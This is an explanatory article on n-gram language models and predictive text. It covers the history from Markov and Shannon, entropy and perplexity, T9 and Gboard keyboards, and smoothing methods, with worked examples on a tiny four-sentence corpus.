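# Autocomplete and n-gram language models: what phrase-level statistical prediction can and cannot capture

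## What does it mean to predict the next word by counting?

Autocomplete software, such as that in a phone keyboard, suggests how a text will continue while someone is typing it. Before neural networks, it mostly relied on stored counts of which words followed which in a body of text, and suggested the words that had followed most often. An n-gram language model is the exact, mathematical form of this method. Speech recognisers, translation programs and spelling correctors have all used n-gram models. They are also the usual point of comparison for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which likewise produce text by predicting one word at a time.

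The corpus is the text from which the counts come. A token is the unit that a model predicts, which is a whole word in the simplest case, though modern systems also use pieces of words. The context is the words that come before the next one. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which most readers would expect "blue" or "clear" and almost nobody would expect "refrigerator". A language model quantifies that expectation by giving every word w a conditional probability P(w | h), the chance that w comes next given the context h (for "history").

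Next-word probabilities are enough to give a probability to a whole sentence. The probability that a text begins "we ate fish" is the probability of starting with "we", times the probability of "ate" after "we", times the probability of "fish" after "we ate". For a sentence of m words:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₘ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₘ | w₁ … wₘ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. The later factors are hard to estimate by counting because their contexts are long. The whole beginning of the sentence would have to appear many times in the corpus, but people keep producing sentences that nobody has written before. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the entire web is too small for this.

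N-gram models get round the difficulty by throwing most of the context away. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words: "fish and" is a bigram (n = 2), "fish and chips" a trigram (n = 3). An n-gram model predicts the next word from the previous n−1 words only, as if nothing earlier mattered. This simplification is the Markov assumption. A bigram model therefore looks at one previous word and a trigram model at two. A unigram model looks at none, and only reflects how common each word is. (Confusingly, people also say "n-gram" when they mean the model.)

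With so short a context, counting becomes practical. Write C(h) for the number of times the context h occurs in the corpus with something after it, and C(h,w) for the number of times w comes straight after it. Then

P(w | h) = C(h,w) / C(h)

The simplest n-gram model consists of this ratio, computed for every context in the corpus. Statisticians call the ratio the maximum likelihood estimate because no other choice of probabilities would make the corpus more probable under the model.

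### A corpus of four sentences

A very small corpus shows the whole procedure:

- we ate fish and chips
- we ate fish and rice
- they sold fish and chips
- they ate bread and butter

"Fish and" occurs three times, followed twice by "chips" and once by "rice", so a trigram model gives "chips" a probability of 2/3 and "rice" 1/3. A bigram model uses only the previous word, "and", which occurs four times, so the probability of "chips" drops to 2/4. To handle the edges of sentences, the modeler adds a start mark before each sentence and an end mark after it and treats both as tokens. Without the end mark, the probabilities would add up to 1 separately for each sentence length, instead of once across sentences of all lengths.

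| Context | Times in the corpus | Next word and its probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| start mark | 4 | we 2/4, they 2/4 |
| they | 2 | sold 1/2, ate 1/2 |
| ate | 3 | fish 2/3, bread 1/3 |
| and | 4 | chips 2/4, rice 1/4, butter 1/4 |
| fish and | 3 | chips 2/3, rice 1/3 |

The bigram model gives the first sentence, "we ate fish and chips", a probability of 1/2 × 1 × 2/3 × 1 × 1/2 × 1, or 1/6. A factor of 1 means the corpus offers only one continuation, such as "ate" after "we". The trigram model gives the same sentence a probability of 1/3 because its longer contexts leave fewer alternatives.

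The bigram model also gives a nonzero probability to some sentences that are not in the corpus. "They ate fish and chips" gets 1/12, because every pair of neighbouring words in it occurs somewhere in the corpus. But "they sold fish and butter" gets 1/16, because "butter" once followed "and", and the model's prediction after "and" doesn't depend on the words before it. The trigram model avoids that mistake, but it also gives zero to "they ate fish and chips", because "they ate fish" never occurred. A longer context makes predictions sharper but leaves fewer examples to support each one. With "they sold fish and" as the context, "chips" would have a probability of 1, based on a single sentence.

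On real text, the ratio captures several kinds of regularity. Jurafsky and Martin use 9,332 sentences that people addressed to the Berkeley Restaurant Project, an early dialogue system for questions about places to eat. "I" occurs 2,533 times in these sentences, and "want" follows it 827 times, a probability of 0.33. The words after "to" are mostly verbs because of English grammar. Many sentences start with "I", which has more to do with people making requests of a machine. "Chinese" follows "want" about six times as often as "English" does, which reflects what people in Berkeley liked to eat. The table stores all of these regularities as numbers attached to pairs of words and doesn't distinguish grammar from taste.

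Multiplying word probabilities quickly gives very small numbers. "I want English food" comes out at 0.000031, and the product for a page of text would be too small for a computer to store. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

### Markov's vowels and Shannon's samples

The method is older than the computer. In January 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov told the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg about his hand count of letters in *Eugene Onegin*, Pushkin's novel in verse. According to American Scientist's *First Links in the Markov Chain* (2013), he took the first 20,000 letters, dropped the spaces and punctuation, and sorted the letters into vowels and consonants. He found 8,638 vowels and 1,104 places where one vowel followed another.

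Dividing the number of double vowels by the number of vowels gives the probability that a vowel follows a vowel, 12.8 percent. This is the same ratio a bigram model uses, with vowels and consonants in place of words. The probability that a vowel follows a consonant was 66.3 percent, as Scientific American reports. If each letter had been independent of the one before, both probabilities would have been about 43 percent, and the text would have contained about 3,700 double vowels instead of 1,104.

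Markov studied Pushkin's poem as part of a dispute with another mathematician, Pavel Nekrasov, not to predict its text. Nekrasov held that the law of large numbers (the tendency of averages to settle down as cases accumulate) applies only to independent events, and he had based an argument for free will on that claim. Since 1906, Markov had been proving that the law also covers chains of events in which each depends on the last. According to Link's *Traces of the Mouth*, the poem was the first real material on which he tested the theory.

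In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that founded information theory, the American mathematician Claude Shannon took the step from describing text to producing it. He treated a source of text as a process that picks one symbol after another according to probabilities, and he generated samples that used more and more of the statistics of English. Picking every letter with equal probability gave strings like "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". Picking each letter according to the two before it gave "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE", which a person can at least pronounce. Picking each word according to the word before it gave a passage that begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer".

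Shannon made that last sample without a table of word pairs. He opened a book at random and wrote down a word, then turned to another page and read until he found the same word again. He wrote down the word that followed it, and then searched for that word in the same way. Common successors turn up more often in such a search, so the procedure draws words with the probabilities of a bigram model without any counting. He remarked that the samples are coherent over about twice the range used to make them. Four or more words in a row from the word-pair sample fit easily into an ordinary sentence, but the passage as a whole has no subject. He would have liked to see the next stage, but he wrote that the labour of searching for longer matches was enormous.

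### How uncertain is the next word?

To compare such models one needs a measure of how much uncertainty they leave, and the 1948 paper supplied it. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In the four-sentence corpus, the probabilities after "and" are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives 1.5 bits. After "fish and" they are 2/3 and 1/3, which gives 0.92 bits. The extra word of context has removed more than a third of the uncertainty.

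In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon calculated how far letter statistics reduce the uncertainty in English text, counting the space as a twenty-seventh letter. With no statistics, the next letter carries 4.76 bits. Letter frequencies reduce this to 4.03, letter pairs to 3.32 and letter triples to about 3.1. The published tables stopped at triples, so Shannon turned to people, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language unconsciously knows an enormous amount about its statistics.

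In Shannon's experiment, the subject saw a passage up to some point, guessed the next letter, and learned the right answer before guessing the one after. In one typical run the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, and the errors clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables. In a second version the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. The subject needed only one guess for 79 of 102 letters.

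To convert the guesses to bits, suppose the subject has an identical twin who would make exactly the same guesses. The twin could rebuild the passage from the list of numbers alone (1, 1, 1, 5, 1 and so on), so the list must contain all the information in the passage. Most of the numbers are ones, so the list has low entropy. This entropy, calculated from how often each number occurs, is an upper limit on the entropy of the text. A second formula gives a lower limit. It holds strictly only for a perfect guesser, though Shannon's rough calculations suggested that it was safe for human guessers too. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, the upper and lower limits were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter.

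These limits are approximate. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii note in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* that the figure of 1.3 bits came from one subject, and they repeated the experiment on a much larger scale with paid volunteers online. Still, the gap between 3.1 bits and roughly 1 bit is too wide to be explained by one person's guessing. Letter triples miss most of what makes English predictable. In principle longer n-grams would capture it, since Shannon defined the entropy of the language as the value that the n-gram figures approach as n goes to infinity, but in practice somebody has to collect the counts.

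For models of words, researchers usually report perplexity instead of entropy. It is the inverse of the probability that the model gives to a text, scaled to the length of the text by taking the N-th root, where N is the number of tokens:

perplexity = P(text)^(−1/N)

The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the average number of bits per token, so the two measures carry the same information, but perplexity is easier to picture. A model with a perplexity of 3 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely words each time, so a lower perplexity is better.

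The choice of test text matters a great deal. The sentence "we ate fish and chips" is in the four-sentence corpus and has six tokens, counting its end mark. The bigram model gives it a probability of 1/6, for a perplexity of 1.35, and the trigram model gives it 1/3, for a perplexity of 1.20, so the trigram model looks better. On the new sentence "they ate fish and chips", the bigram model's perplexity is 1.51, but the trigram model's is infinite because it gives the sentence a probability of zero. Testing on the corpus itself mostly measures how much of it a model has stored, and a large enough table could store all of it and still be useless for predicting new text.

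Researchers therefore divide their text before they count anything. They take the counts from one part, the training set, and measure perplexity on another, the test set. Jurafsky and Martin advise running the final test once or very few times, because repeatedly adjusting a model after seeing its test score fits the model to the test set. They recommend using a third part, the development set, for these adjustments.

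Jurafsky and Martin took counts from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested the resulting models on 1.5 million other words from the same newspaper. The unigram model had a perplexity of 962, the bigram model 170 and the trigram model 109, so the first word of context lowered perplexity much more than the second. Perplexities can be compared only between models with the same vocabulary. Lower perplexity usually goes with better speech recognition or translation but does not guarantee it, so they recommend checking any gain on the task itself.

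## How did predictive text work before neural networks?

Most people first used predictive text on phones with fewer keys than letters, where it worked out which word they had just typed rather than predicting the next one.

### Eight keys for twenty-six letters

A phone keypad spreads the alphabet over eight keys, so 2 stands for a, b or c. In the older method, multitap, people pressed 2 once for "a", twice for "b" and three times for "c". T9, short for "text on nine keys", needs only one press per letter and finds the word in a dictionary. Dale Grover, Martin King and Cliff Kushler patented it as a *Reduced keyboard disambiguating computer* (1998). They had started with a system that let disabled people type with their eyes. Its headset could distinguish only eight directions of gaze, and the inventors noticed that phones also had eight letter keys. By 2010 more than four billion devices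 had T9.

The phone stores a list of words with a frequency for each. If someone presses 4, 6, 6, 3, the three letters on each key make 81 possible strings, but most of them ("inmd", for instance) are not words. The matching words in the list include "good", "home", "gone" and "hood". The phone shows the most frequent match first, and a Next key steps through the rest. In a million words of American writing from the early 1960s, "home" occurs 547 times and "gone" 195 times, but "good" is more common than either, so it comes first. This is true even after "are you" or "she has", because basic T9 ignores earlier words. In n-gram terms, it is a unigram model restricted to the words that fit the keys.

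This crude ranking works surprisingly well. MacKenzie (2002), in *KSPC (Keystrokes per Character) as a Characteristic of Text Entry Techniques*, calculated its cost from a list of 64,566 words and their frequencies in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 90 million words. The measure is

KSPC = Σ (K × F) / Σ (C × F)

where the sums run over all words, K is the number of key presses a word needs (including any presses of Next), C is its number of characters and F is its frequency. Both K and C include the space after the word. An ordinary keyboard scores 1 and multitap 2.03. Dictionary lookup scores 1.0072, or about one extra press every 28 words. The keys 2253, for example, fit "able", "cake", "bald" and "calf", but "able" accounts for almost nine in ten occurrences of the four.

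That score assumes that people type only words in the dictionary, which MacKenzie calls a generous assumption, since text messages are full of slang and abbreviations. If a word is missing, the phone shows a wrong word or nothing, and the user has to go back to multitap. A rival system, LetterWise, avoided the problem by storing probabilities for short runs of letters instead of a dictionary. If someone types "th" at the start of a word and then presses 3, "e" is far more likely than "d" or "f". LetterWise needs 1.15 presses per character, more than T9, but it can handle new words.

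Context would have helped T9 only a little. In *Improved Word List Ordering for Text Entry on Ambiguous Keypads*, Gong, Tarasewich and MacKenzie (2008) supplemented word frequency with whether a word's part of speech fits the words before it and how often it shares a sentence with words already typed. In their example, "The dog was really sick and barked all night", "dog" makes "barked" more likely, but an n-gram would have to be six words long to connect them, and phones of the time had no room for a table of six-word sequences.

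In simulations on text from the British National Corpus, word frequency alone put the right word first 95.98 percent of the time on an eight-key layout, and adding context raised this to 96.49 percent. On a layout with only three letter keys, context raised accuracy from 67.58 to 71.82 percent. In a test of the three-key layout, 32 people typed 9.6 percent faster and made 21.2 percent fewer errors with context. The larger gain on three keys may be explained by how much information each press carries. Shannon estimated the uncertainty of a letter in running text at roughly 1 bit. A press on one of eight keys can carry up to 3 bits, so the key presses alone nearly determine the word. A press on one of three keys carries at most 1.6 bits, so the program has to guess more.

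### Completing text from its beginning

Other programs tried to save key presses by guessing text the user had not typed yet. Developers built many of the early programs for people with physical disabilities, for whom every key press can be an effort. PAL, a portable device from 1985, suggested common words that matched the letters typed so far.

The Reactive Keyboard went further because it did not need a fixed word list. It built its model from the text people entered, so it adapted to their vocabulary (Darragh and Witten, 1989). It updated the model as they wrote, and they entered text by pointing at a menu of predictions, according to the report *The Reactive Keyboard*. Darragh, Witten and James published an account of the device in 1990.

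The method had already worked in a simpler device, a calculator that learned repetitive calculations. It stored every run of four key presses. Whenever the last three presses matched the start of a stored run, it predicted the fourth, much as a 4-gram model does with words. On three repetitive problems in a row, it predicted over 75 percent of the presses, and fewer than 1.5 percent of its predictions were wrong.

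The Reactive Keyboard stores runs of characters of different lengths in a tree. To make a prediction, it finds the longest run of the most recent characters that is already in the tree. It then offers the continuations, starting with those from the longest and most frequent matches.

Suppose the tree holds the four-sentence corpus used earlier. A user who types "hot fish and" gets "chips" first and "rice" second, because "fish and" is the longest match and "chips" followed it twice. A user who types "cod and" gets "butter", because the longest match is "d and", which occurs only in "bread and butter". The program compares letters, so it matches "cod" with "bread" because both end in "d", even though cod has more in common with fish.

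Researchers usually judge such programs by keystroke savings, the percentage of key presses that a user avoids compared with typing every character. MacKenzie gives the example of typing "vegetable" on a keyboard that lists the five most frequent words beginning with the letters typed so far. More frequent words, such as "very" and "vehicle", fill the list until the user has typed "veg", when "vegetable" appears in third place. Typing those three letters and tapping the word, which also adds the space, takes four presses instead of ten, a saving of 60 percent.

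Programs usually do this kind of lookup with a prefix tree, or trie. Each branch stands for a letter, and each point where branches meet stores the most frequent word that begins with the letters on the path to it. Looking up "veg" takes three steps, however many words the tree holds. If there is no branch for the next letter, no word in the corpus begins that way, and the program can't suggest one.

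In *Effects of Context and Recency in Scaled Word Completion*, Van den Bosch (2011) measured how many keystrokes such a tree saves and how much context adds to the savings. He built trees from up to 30 million words of English and Dutch news text and tested them on 100,000 later words in each language. The program showed one suggestion at a time, and a simulated user accepted every correct one as soon as it appeared.

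Without context, savings levelled off at about 32 percent as he added more text. He then extended the tree to the last 15 characters typed, which usually include at least one earlier word. This added up to 15 percentage points, and savings were still rising at 30 million words. More text mostly adds rare words to a plain word list, but it also keeps adding evidence about which words occur together. Adding a prediction of the following word and a memory for recent words brought the best version's savings to 54.0 percent in English and 50.1 percent in Dutch.

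He also tried a word trigram model on the Dutch text. It predicted 20.4 percent of next words correctly but saved only 14.0 percent of keystrokes, because it was best at predicting short words such as articles and prepositions. Longer words, which would save more typing, are usually harder to predict.

These savings are upper limits because people need time to read the suggestions. In an online experiment, 170 people typed phrases on their phones with simulated suggestions. Using the suggestions saved them 3.43 characters per phrase but took about two seconds longer than typing the words, so they wrote more slowly overall. Suggestions may well save time for someone who needs several seconds for each key press.

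### Completing a search query

A search box can use the same kind of tree, built from a log of past queries instead. Each path spells a whole query, with a count of how often people have sent it. As someone types, the program follows the letters down the tree and shows the most popular queries below the point it has reached. A single letter may have millions of queries below it, so the program finds the top few for each point in advance and stores them there.

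Here is an invented log with four queries:

| Past query | Times sent |
| --- | --- |
| weather tomorrow | 700 |
| weather in leeds | 400 |
| wedding dress | 300 |
| web mail | 200 |

Typing "we" brings up "weather tomorrow" first, and typing "wed" leaves only "wedding dress". Because people wrote every query in the log, the suggestions usually make sense from beginning to end, unlike Shannon's word-pair sample. But popularity is a poor predictor of what a particular person wants. A query about this morning's news also starts with a low count, so it ranks low unless the program gives extra weight to recent searches.

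The tree returns no suggestions for a beginning that nobody has typed, such as "weather tomorrow in". The log contains both "weather tomorrow" and "weather in leeds", but the tree can only return whole queries and cannot join parts of two of them. A bigram model with counts from the same log would suggest "leeds", because "leeds" once followed "in". It would also suggest "leeds" after "jobs in" or "made in", based on the same evidence. Storing whole queries therefore gives well-formed suggestions for common requests but none for new ones. Storing pieces of queries gives suggestions for both, but some of them make no sense.

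### Next words on a touchscreen

Touchscreens gave each letter its own key again, but the keys are small and fingers often miss them. The keyboard now has to guess the letters as well as the words. It does this by combining a model of where fingers land with a language model:

P(word | touches, context) ∝ P(touches | word) × P(word | context)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If a touch lands halfway between "i" and "o", the first factor is about the same for "chips" and "chops". The second factor is higher for "chips" after "fish and", and higher for "chops" after "grilled lamb".

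*Language Model Personalization for Improved Touchscreen Typing* (Adhikary and Vertanen, 2023) shows how much the language model contributes, using a simulation of people typing emails with slightly inaccurate touches. Choosing the nearest key for each touch got 39.3 percent of words wrong. An n-gram model over runs of 12 characters, with counts from 504 million words of online text, reduced this to 2.17 percent.

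The same language model can suggest a word before the user has typed any of it. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (Hard et al., 2018) describes how Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, did this before it had a neural network. Its main English model was a 5-gram model. It looked for the longest stored context that matched the end of the text and took the most probable next words from there. It also considered shorter contexts, and used smoothing to estimate probabilities for word combinations that had no counts. Gboard showed the best suggestion in the middle of a strip above the keys, with the next two on either side.

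The table had to fit on a cheap phone and respond within about 20 milliseconds. Its 1.25 million n-grams included 164,000 single words and about 1.1 million sequences of two to five words. Those single words can form almost 27 billion pairs, most of them nonsense, but the table also had to leave out many ordinary phrases. *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019) notes that keyboards typically store longer n-grams for only part of their vocabulary, so the table may contain a rare word but no phrases that include it. SwiftKey, another popular keyboard app, also ranked words with n-gram counts in its early years.

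General counts cannot include a user's friends or workplace slang, so Gboard added n-gram models of the user's typing history, contacts and email. A simple way to adapt to one person is a cache, which keeps the words used recently and raises their probability:

P(w | h) = (1 − λ) × P_general(w | h) + λ × P_cache(w)

P_cache(w) is the share of recent words that were w, and λ is the weight given to the cache, between 0 and 1. Suppose "Noriega" has a general probability of 1 in 100,000, but the user has typed it three times in the last 300 words. With λ = 0.1, the cache raises its probability about a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000, without using any information about the text's topic.

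A cache of recent words works because people use words in bursts. Suppose a name such as Noriega has probability p of appearing in a document. If occurrences were independent, the chance of seeing it twice would be around p². Kenneth Church put the chance of two Noriegas closer to p/2 in the title of a paper that van den Bosch cites. For a name that appears in one document in a thousand, that is about 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in a million. IBM's speech researchers found in 1991 that a cache cut word errors by 24 percent once someone had dictated the first few hundred words of a document.

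A cache of recent words is most useful when the general model is weak. Van den Bosch gave his program a cache of the last 300 words, about the length of a newspaper article. When the main tree held little text, the cache raised keystroke savings by about 11 percentage points. At 30 million words the gain was only about 4 points, because the tree already contained most of the words the cache could supply.

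A plain cache also ignores context, so it gives the user's name the same boost after "Best regards" as anywhere else. Prediction by partial matching can predict the name from those words. This method, which comes from text compression, stores recent runs of characters and uses the longest match, much like the Reactive Keyboard. Adhikary and Vertanen compared the two methods on text from 44 employees of the energy company Enron, using 1,520 words from each person to adapt the models and another 1,520 to test them. With inaccurate touches, the general model saved 43.6 percent of keystrokes. The cache raised this to 45.3 percent and partial matching to 46.9 percent.

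### The n-gram model against a small network on Gboard

Hard and colleagues then tested a neural network against Gboard's n-gram model, first on stored text and then with real users. The network was recurrent, meaning that it processed words one at a time and updated a list of numbers summarising the words so far. Its vocabulary had only 10,000 words, and it took up 1.4 megabytes. They trained one copy on Google's servers, using about 7.5 billion sentences from users who had agreed to share snippets of their typing. They trained a second copy on 1.5 million phones by federated learning, in which each phone computes changes to the network from its own text and sends back the changes but not the text.

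The main measure was recall, the share of words that the keyboard predicted correctly. In the live test, recall was how often one of the keyboard's suggestions matched what the user typed next, out of all the times it showed suggestions. This lowers the live figures, since people often open a keyboard and type nothing.

| Test | N-gram model | Network trained on servers | Network trained on phones |
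| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared snippets, first suggestion | 13.0% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Shared snippets, any of three | 22.1% | 27.1% | 27.0% |
| Text kept on phones, first suggestion | 12.5% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| Live use, first suggestion | 5.24% | 5.76% | 5.82% |
| Live use, any of three | 11.05% | 13.63% | 13.75% |
| Live use, suggestions tapped | 2.13% | 2.36% | 2.35% |

The network did better on every measure, although the n-gram model had 16 times as many words and used the person's own history and contacts. But the gain was modest. In live use, the first suggestion was right about a tenth more often, and people tapped suggestions about a tenth more often.

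The network's longer memory can explain little of the result on the shared snippets. Their sentences averaged 4.1 words, so the four-word context of a 5-gram model already covered most of the preceding words. The network must have made better use of the same few words or learned from better text. The test cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers trained the networks on Gboard users' own typing but used the n-gram model as it was. *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* notes that n-gram models also work best when their training corpus closely resembles the text they have to predict.

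Gboard adopted the network for its next-word suggestions. Researchers extracted the model from the app for *Two Models are Better than One* (2022), a study of whether federated learning keeps typing private, and found a network of nearly the same size, with a vocabulary of 9,502 words. By 2023, Google was also using models trained on users' phones for corrections and longer completions, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023). *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder* (2024) is about a neural approach to the decoder, the part that turns touches into words. SwiftKey had introduced a neural network in 2016, and Apple announced a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, for the iPhone's keyboard in 2023.

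Neural networks are the norm on the big companies' keyboards in 2025 and 2026, though outsiders know few details. Adhikary and Vertanen could not compare their system with Gboard or the iPhone keyboard, partly because the companies do not publish their language models. Researchers have also used much larger models to return to T9's problem of working out the intended word when each key stands for several letters. *3-Key-Input* (2026) tests keyboards with two to five keys, comparing a dictionary tree alone with versions that use the language models GPT-2 and GPT-4o.

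Some keyboards still use count-based models. *jKey 2026.1*, the announcement of a new version of an iPhone keyboard, advertises "a real language model" and "no AI". The model is a table of 95,243 words, 652,518 word pairs and 545,035 word triples. After "how are", it suggests "you".

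## What does a count-based model do with word sequences it has never seen?

Most possible word sequences never occur in a corpus, however large it is. This problem is called sparsity. A vocabulary of 100,000 words can form 10¹⁰ bigrams and 10¹⁵ trigrams. A corpus of a billion words contains at most a billion trigrams, so it covers at most one in a million of the possible ones. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but many are ordinary English. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a corpus that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but happens not to contain "ruby slippers".

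Shakespeare's works are a small corpus, with 884,647 tokens (counting punctuation marks), of which 29,066 are distinct. The distinct tokens could form 844 million bigrams, so at least 99.9 percent of the possible bigrams never appear in the corpus. In a 4-gram model of the same text, only six tokens can follow "It cannot be": "but", "I", "that", "thus", "this" and the full stop. One of the random sentences Jurafsky and Martin generated from this model, "It cannot be but so", appears word for word in *King John*.

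A count of zero does more harm than a count that is too low, because a single zero gives the whole sentence a probability of zero. This happened to "they ate fish and chips" in the trigram model of the four-sentence corpus. In a speech recogniser, a zero for the right words prevents the program from outputting them, however clearly someone says them.

In 1969 the linguist Noam Chomsky called the notion of the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless one". According to Peter Norvig's essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Chomsky's main argument was that a new sentence must have a probability of zero, although people produce new sentences all the time. The plain ratio of counts does give unseen sequences a probability of zero. Norvig replies that modelers don't have to use the plain ratio, and that in practice they correct it by smoothing, which moves some probability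 from sequences in the corpus to sequences missing from it.

The four-sentence corpus is small enough to show how each method of smoothing works. Without start and end marks it has 20 tokens and 10 different words. They form 16 bigrams, of which 11 are distinct:

| Count | Bigrams |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | fish and |
| 2 | we ate, ate fish, and chips |
| 1 | and rice, and butter, they ate, they sold, sold fish, ate bread, bread and |

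Ten words can form 100 bigrams, so the other 89 have a count of zero.

### Adding one to every count

The simplest remedy is to pretend that every possible bigram occurred once more than it did. If V is the number of words in the vocabulary, then

P(w | h) = (C(h,w) + 1) / (C(h) + V)

The V in the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1, since each of the V possible next words has gained one count. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule of this kind in 1812.

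After "and", which occurs four times, the probability of "chips" falls from 2/4 to 3/14. "Rice" and "butter" each fall from 1/4 to 2/14, and the seven words that never followed "and" rise from 0 to 1/14 each. Together those seven words now have half the probability, which is far too much for unseen continuations.

Add-one smoothing distorts probabilities more when the vocabulary is larger. The restaurant sentences from Berkeley contain 1,446 distinct words, and "Chinese" occurs 158 times. Smoothing therefore adds 1,446 imaginary observations to the 158 real ones. The probability of "food" after "Chinese" drops from 0.52 to 0.052, and that of "to" after "want" drops from 0.66 to 0.26. Adding a fraction k instead of 1 changes the probabilities less. With k = 0.1, "chips" keeps a probability of 0.42 after "and". But Jurafsky and Martin report that it still works badly for language models.

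Add-one smoothing also treats all missing sequences alike. *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1996) gives the example of a corpus that contains neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou". Both get the same probability, although "the" is much more common than "thou".

### How much probability belongs to the unseen?

Counts of one are unreliable too. In *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, Goodman (2001) imagines a corpus in which "party on" occurs 20 times. "Stan" follows it once, in "party on Stan Chen's birthday", and "Tuesday" never does. Dividing the counts gives "Stan" a probability of 1/20 and "Tuesday" zero. The estimate for "Stan" is much too high and the one for "Tuesday" is too low, so it makes sense to take probability from words like "Stan" and give it to words like "Tuesday".

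The Good–Turing estimate is a way to calculate how much to take. The British statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Write n₁ for the number of distinct bigrams that occur once, n₂ for the number that occur twice, and so on. A bigram that occurs r times should count as if it had occurred r* times, where

r* = (r + 1) × nᵣ₊₁ / nᵣ

A thought experiment helps explain the formula. If we remove one of the 16 bigrams from the four-sentence corpus at random and treat it as new text, there is a 7/16 chance that it occurred only once and so does not appear in the rest of the corpus. This suggests that the next bigram someone writes has about a 7/16 chance of being new. In general the chance is n₁/N, where n₁ is the number of bigrams that occurred once and N is the total number of bigrams in the corpus. Goodman calls it "quite an amazing and generally useful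 fact" that we can use the number of things that have happened once to estimate how often to expect something that has never happened.

The same experiment gives the corrected counts. In 6 of the 16 cases, the removed bigram is one of the three that occurred twice, so the rest of the corpus contains it once. Bigrams with a count of one should then share 6/16 of the probability. There are seven of them, so each should count as 6/7 of an occurrence, or 0.86, instead of 1. The formula gives the same answer, 2 × 3/7 = 6/7.

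On such a small corpus the estimate soon fails. No bigram occurs four times, so the corrected count of "fish and", the most frequent bigram, is 4 × 0/1 = 0. The estimate is accurate only where each n is large, which in a real corpus means for low counts, and these are also the counts that most need correcting.

Good–Turing also provides no way to rank the 89 missing bigrams, which together receive 7/16 of the probability. Modelers therefore use it as a component of other methods, which use shorter contexts to estimate which missing bigrams are more likely.

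### Falling back on a shorter context

If the corpus has no example of "party on Tuesday", it may still have many of "on Tuesday", and it will almost certainly have "Tuesday". In 1980 Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer of IBM described a general way to combine contexts of different lengths by taking a weighted average. This is interpolation. For a word w after the two words u and v,

P(w | u v) = λ₃ × P₃(w | u v) + λ₂ × P₂(w | v) + λ₁ × P₁(w)

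P₃, P₂ and P₁ are the plain trigram, bigram and unigram ratios, and the three weights add up to 1.

One version uses only bigrams and unigrams, weighted 3/4 and 1/4. After "and", "chips" gets 3/4 × 2/4 + 1/4 × 2/20 = 0.40. "Fish" never follows "and", but it makes up 3 of the 20 tokens, so it gets 1/4 × 3/20 = 0.038. "Bread" occurs once and gets 0.013. Unseen bigrams now get a higher probability when their second word is more common, which also solves the problem of "burnish thou".

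Jelinek and Mercer had to set the weights on text separate from the corpus that supplied the counts. Every trigram in that corpus has already been counted, so the best weights for predicting that corpus would put everything on the longest context. The best weight also depends on the context, because counts from a context seen thousands of times are more reliable than counts from one seen twice. There is too little text to set a separate weight for every context, so their colleagues at IBM grouped contexts by how often they occurred and gave each group one weight.

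Frequency is not the only thing that matters, though. If a context occurs ten times and the same word follows each time, its counts are better evidence than if ten different words follow. Witten–Bell smoothing, which Timothy Bell and Ian Witten (of the Reactive Keyboard) developed for text compression, takes this into account without any separate text. If T(h) is the number of different words that have followed h, the shorter context gets a weight of

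T(h) / (T(h) + C(h))

Three different words follow the four occurrences of "and", so the shorter context gets 3/7. Only "and" follows the three occurrences of "fish", so the shorter context gets 1/4 there.

Slava Katz, also at IBM, proposed a different combination in 1987. In Katz backoff, the model consults the shorter context only for words that never followed the longer one:

P(w | h) = C*(h,w) / C(h) if h was followed by w in the corpus

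P(w | h) = α(h) × P(w | h′) if it was not

C* is the count after a Good–Turing correction, h′ is the context without its first word, and α(h) is the number that makes the probabilities after h add up to 1. Katz suggested correcting only counts of five or less and leaving higher counts unchanged.

With the corrected counts from the small corpus, "chips" gets a probability of 1/4 after "and", while "rice" and "butter" get 0.86/4, or 0.214 each. That leaves 0.321 for the seven words that never followed "and". These words make up 16 of the 20 tokens, or 0.8, so α is 0.321/0.8, about 0.40. "Fish" then gets 0.40 × 3/20 = 0.060 and "bread" gets 0.40 × 1/20 = 0.020.

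Calculating α for every context takes a lot of work when the table is very large. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google dropped it, along with the corrections to the counts, and called the result "stupid backoff". If the longer context has no example of the word, the model moves to the shorter one and multiplies by 0.4:

S(w | h) = C(h,w) / C(h) if h was followed by w in the corpus

S(w | h) = 0.4 × S(w | h′) if it was not

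The trigram "bread and chips" does not occur in the four sentences, but "chips" follows "and" two times out of four, so its score is 0.4 × 2/4 = 0.2. Neither "bread and fish" nor "and fish" occurs, so the model uses the frequency of "fish" alone, and the score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 3/20 = 0.024. "Bread and butter" scores 1 because "butter" is the only word that follows "bread and".

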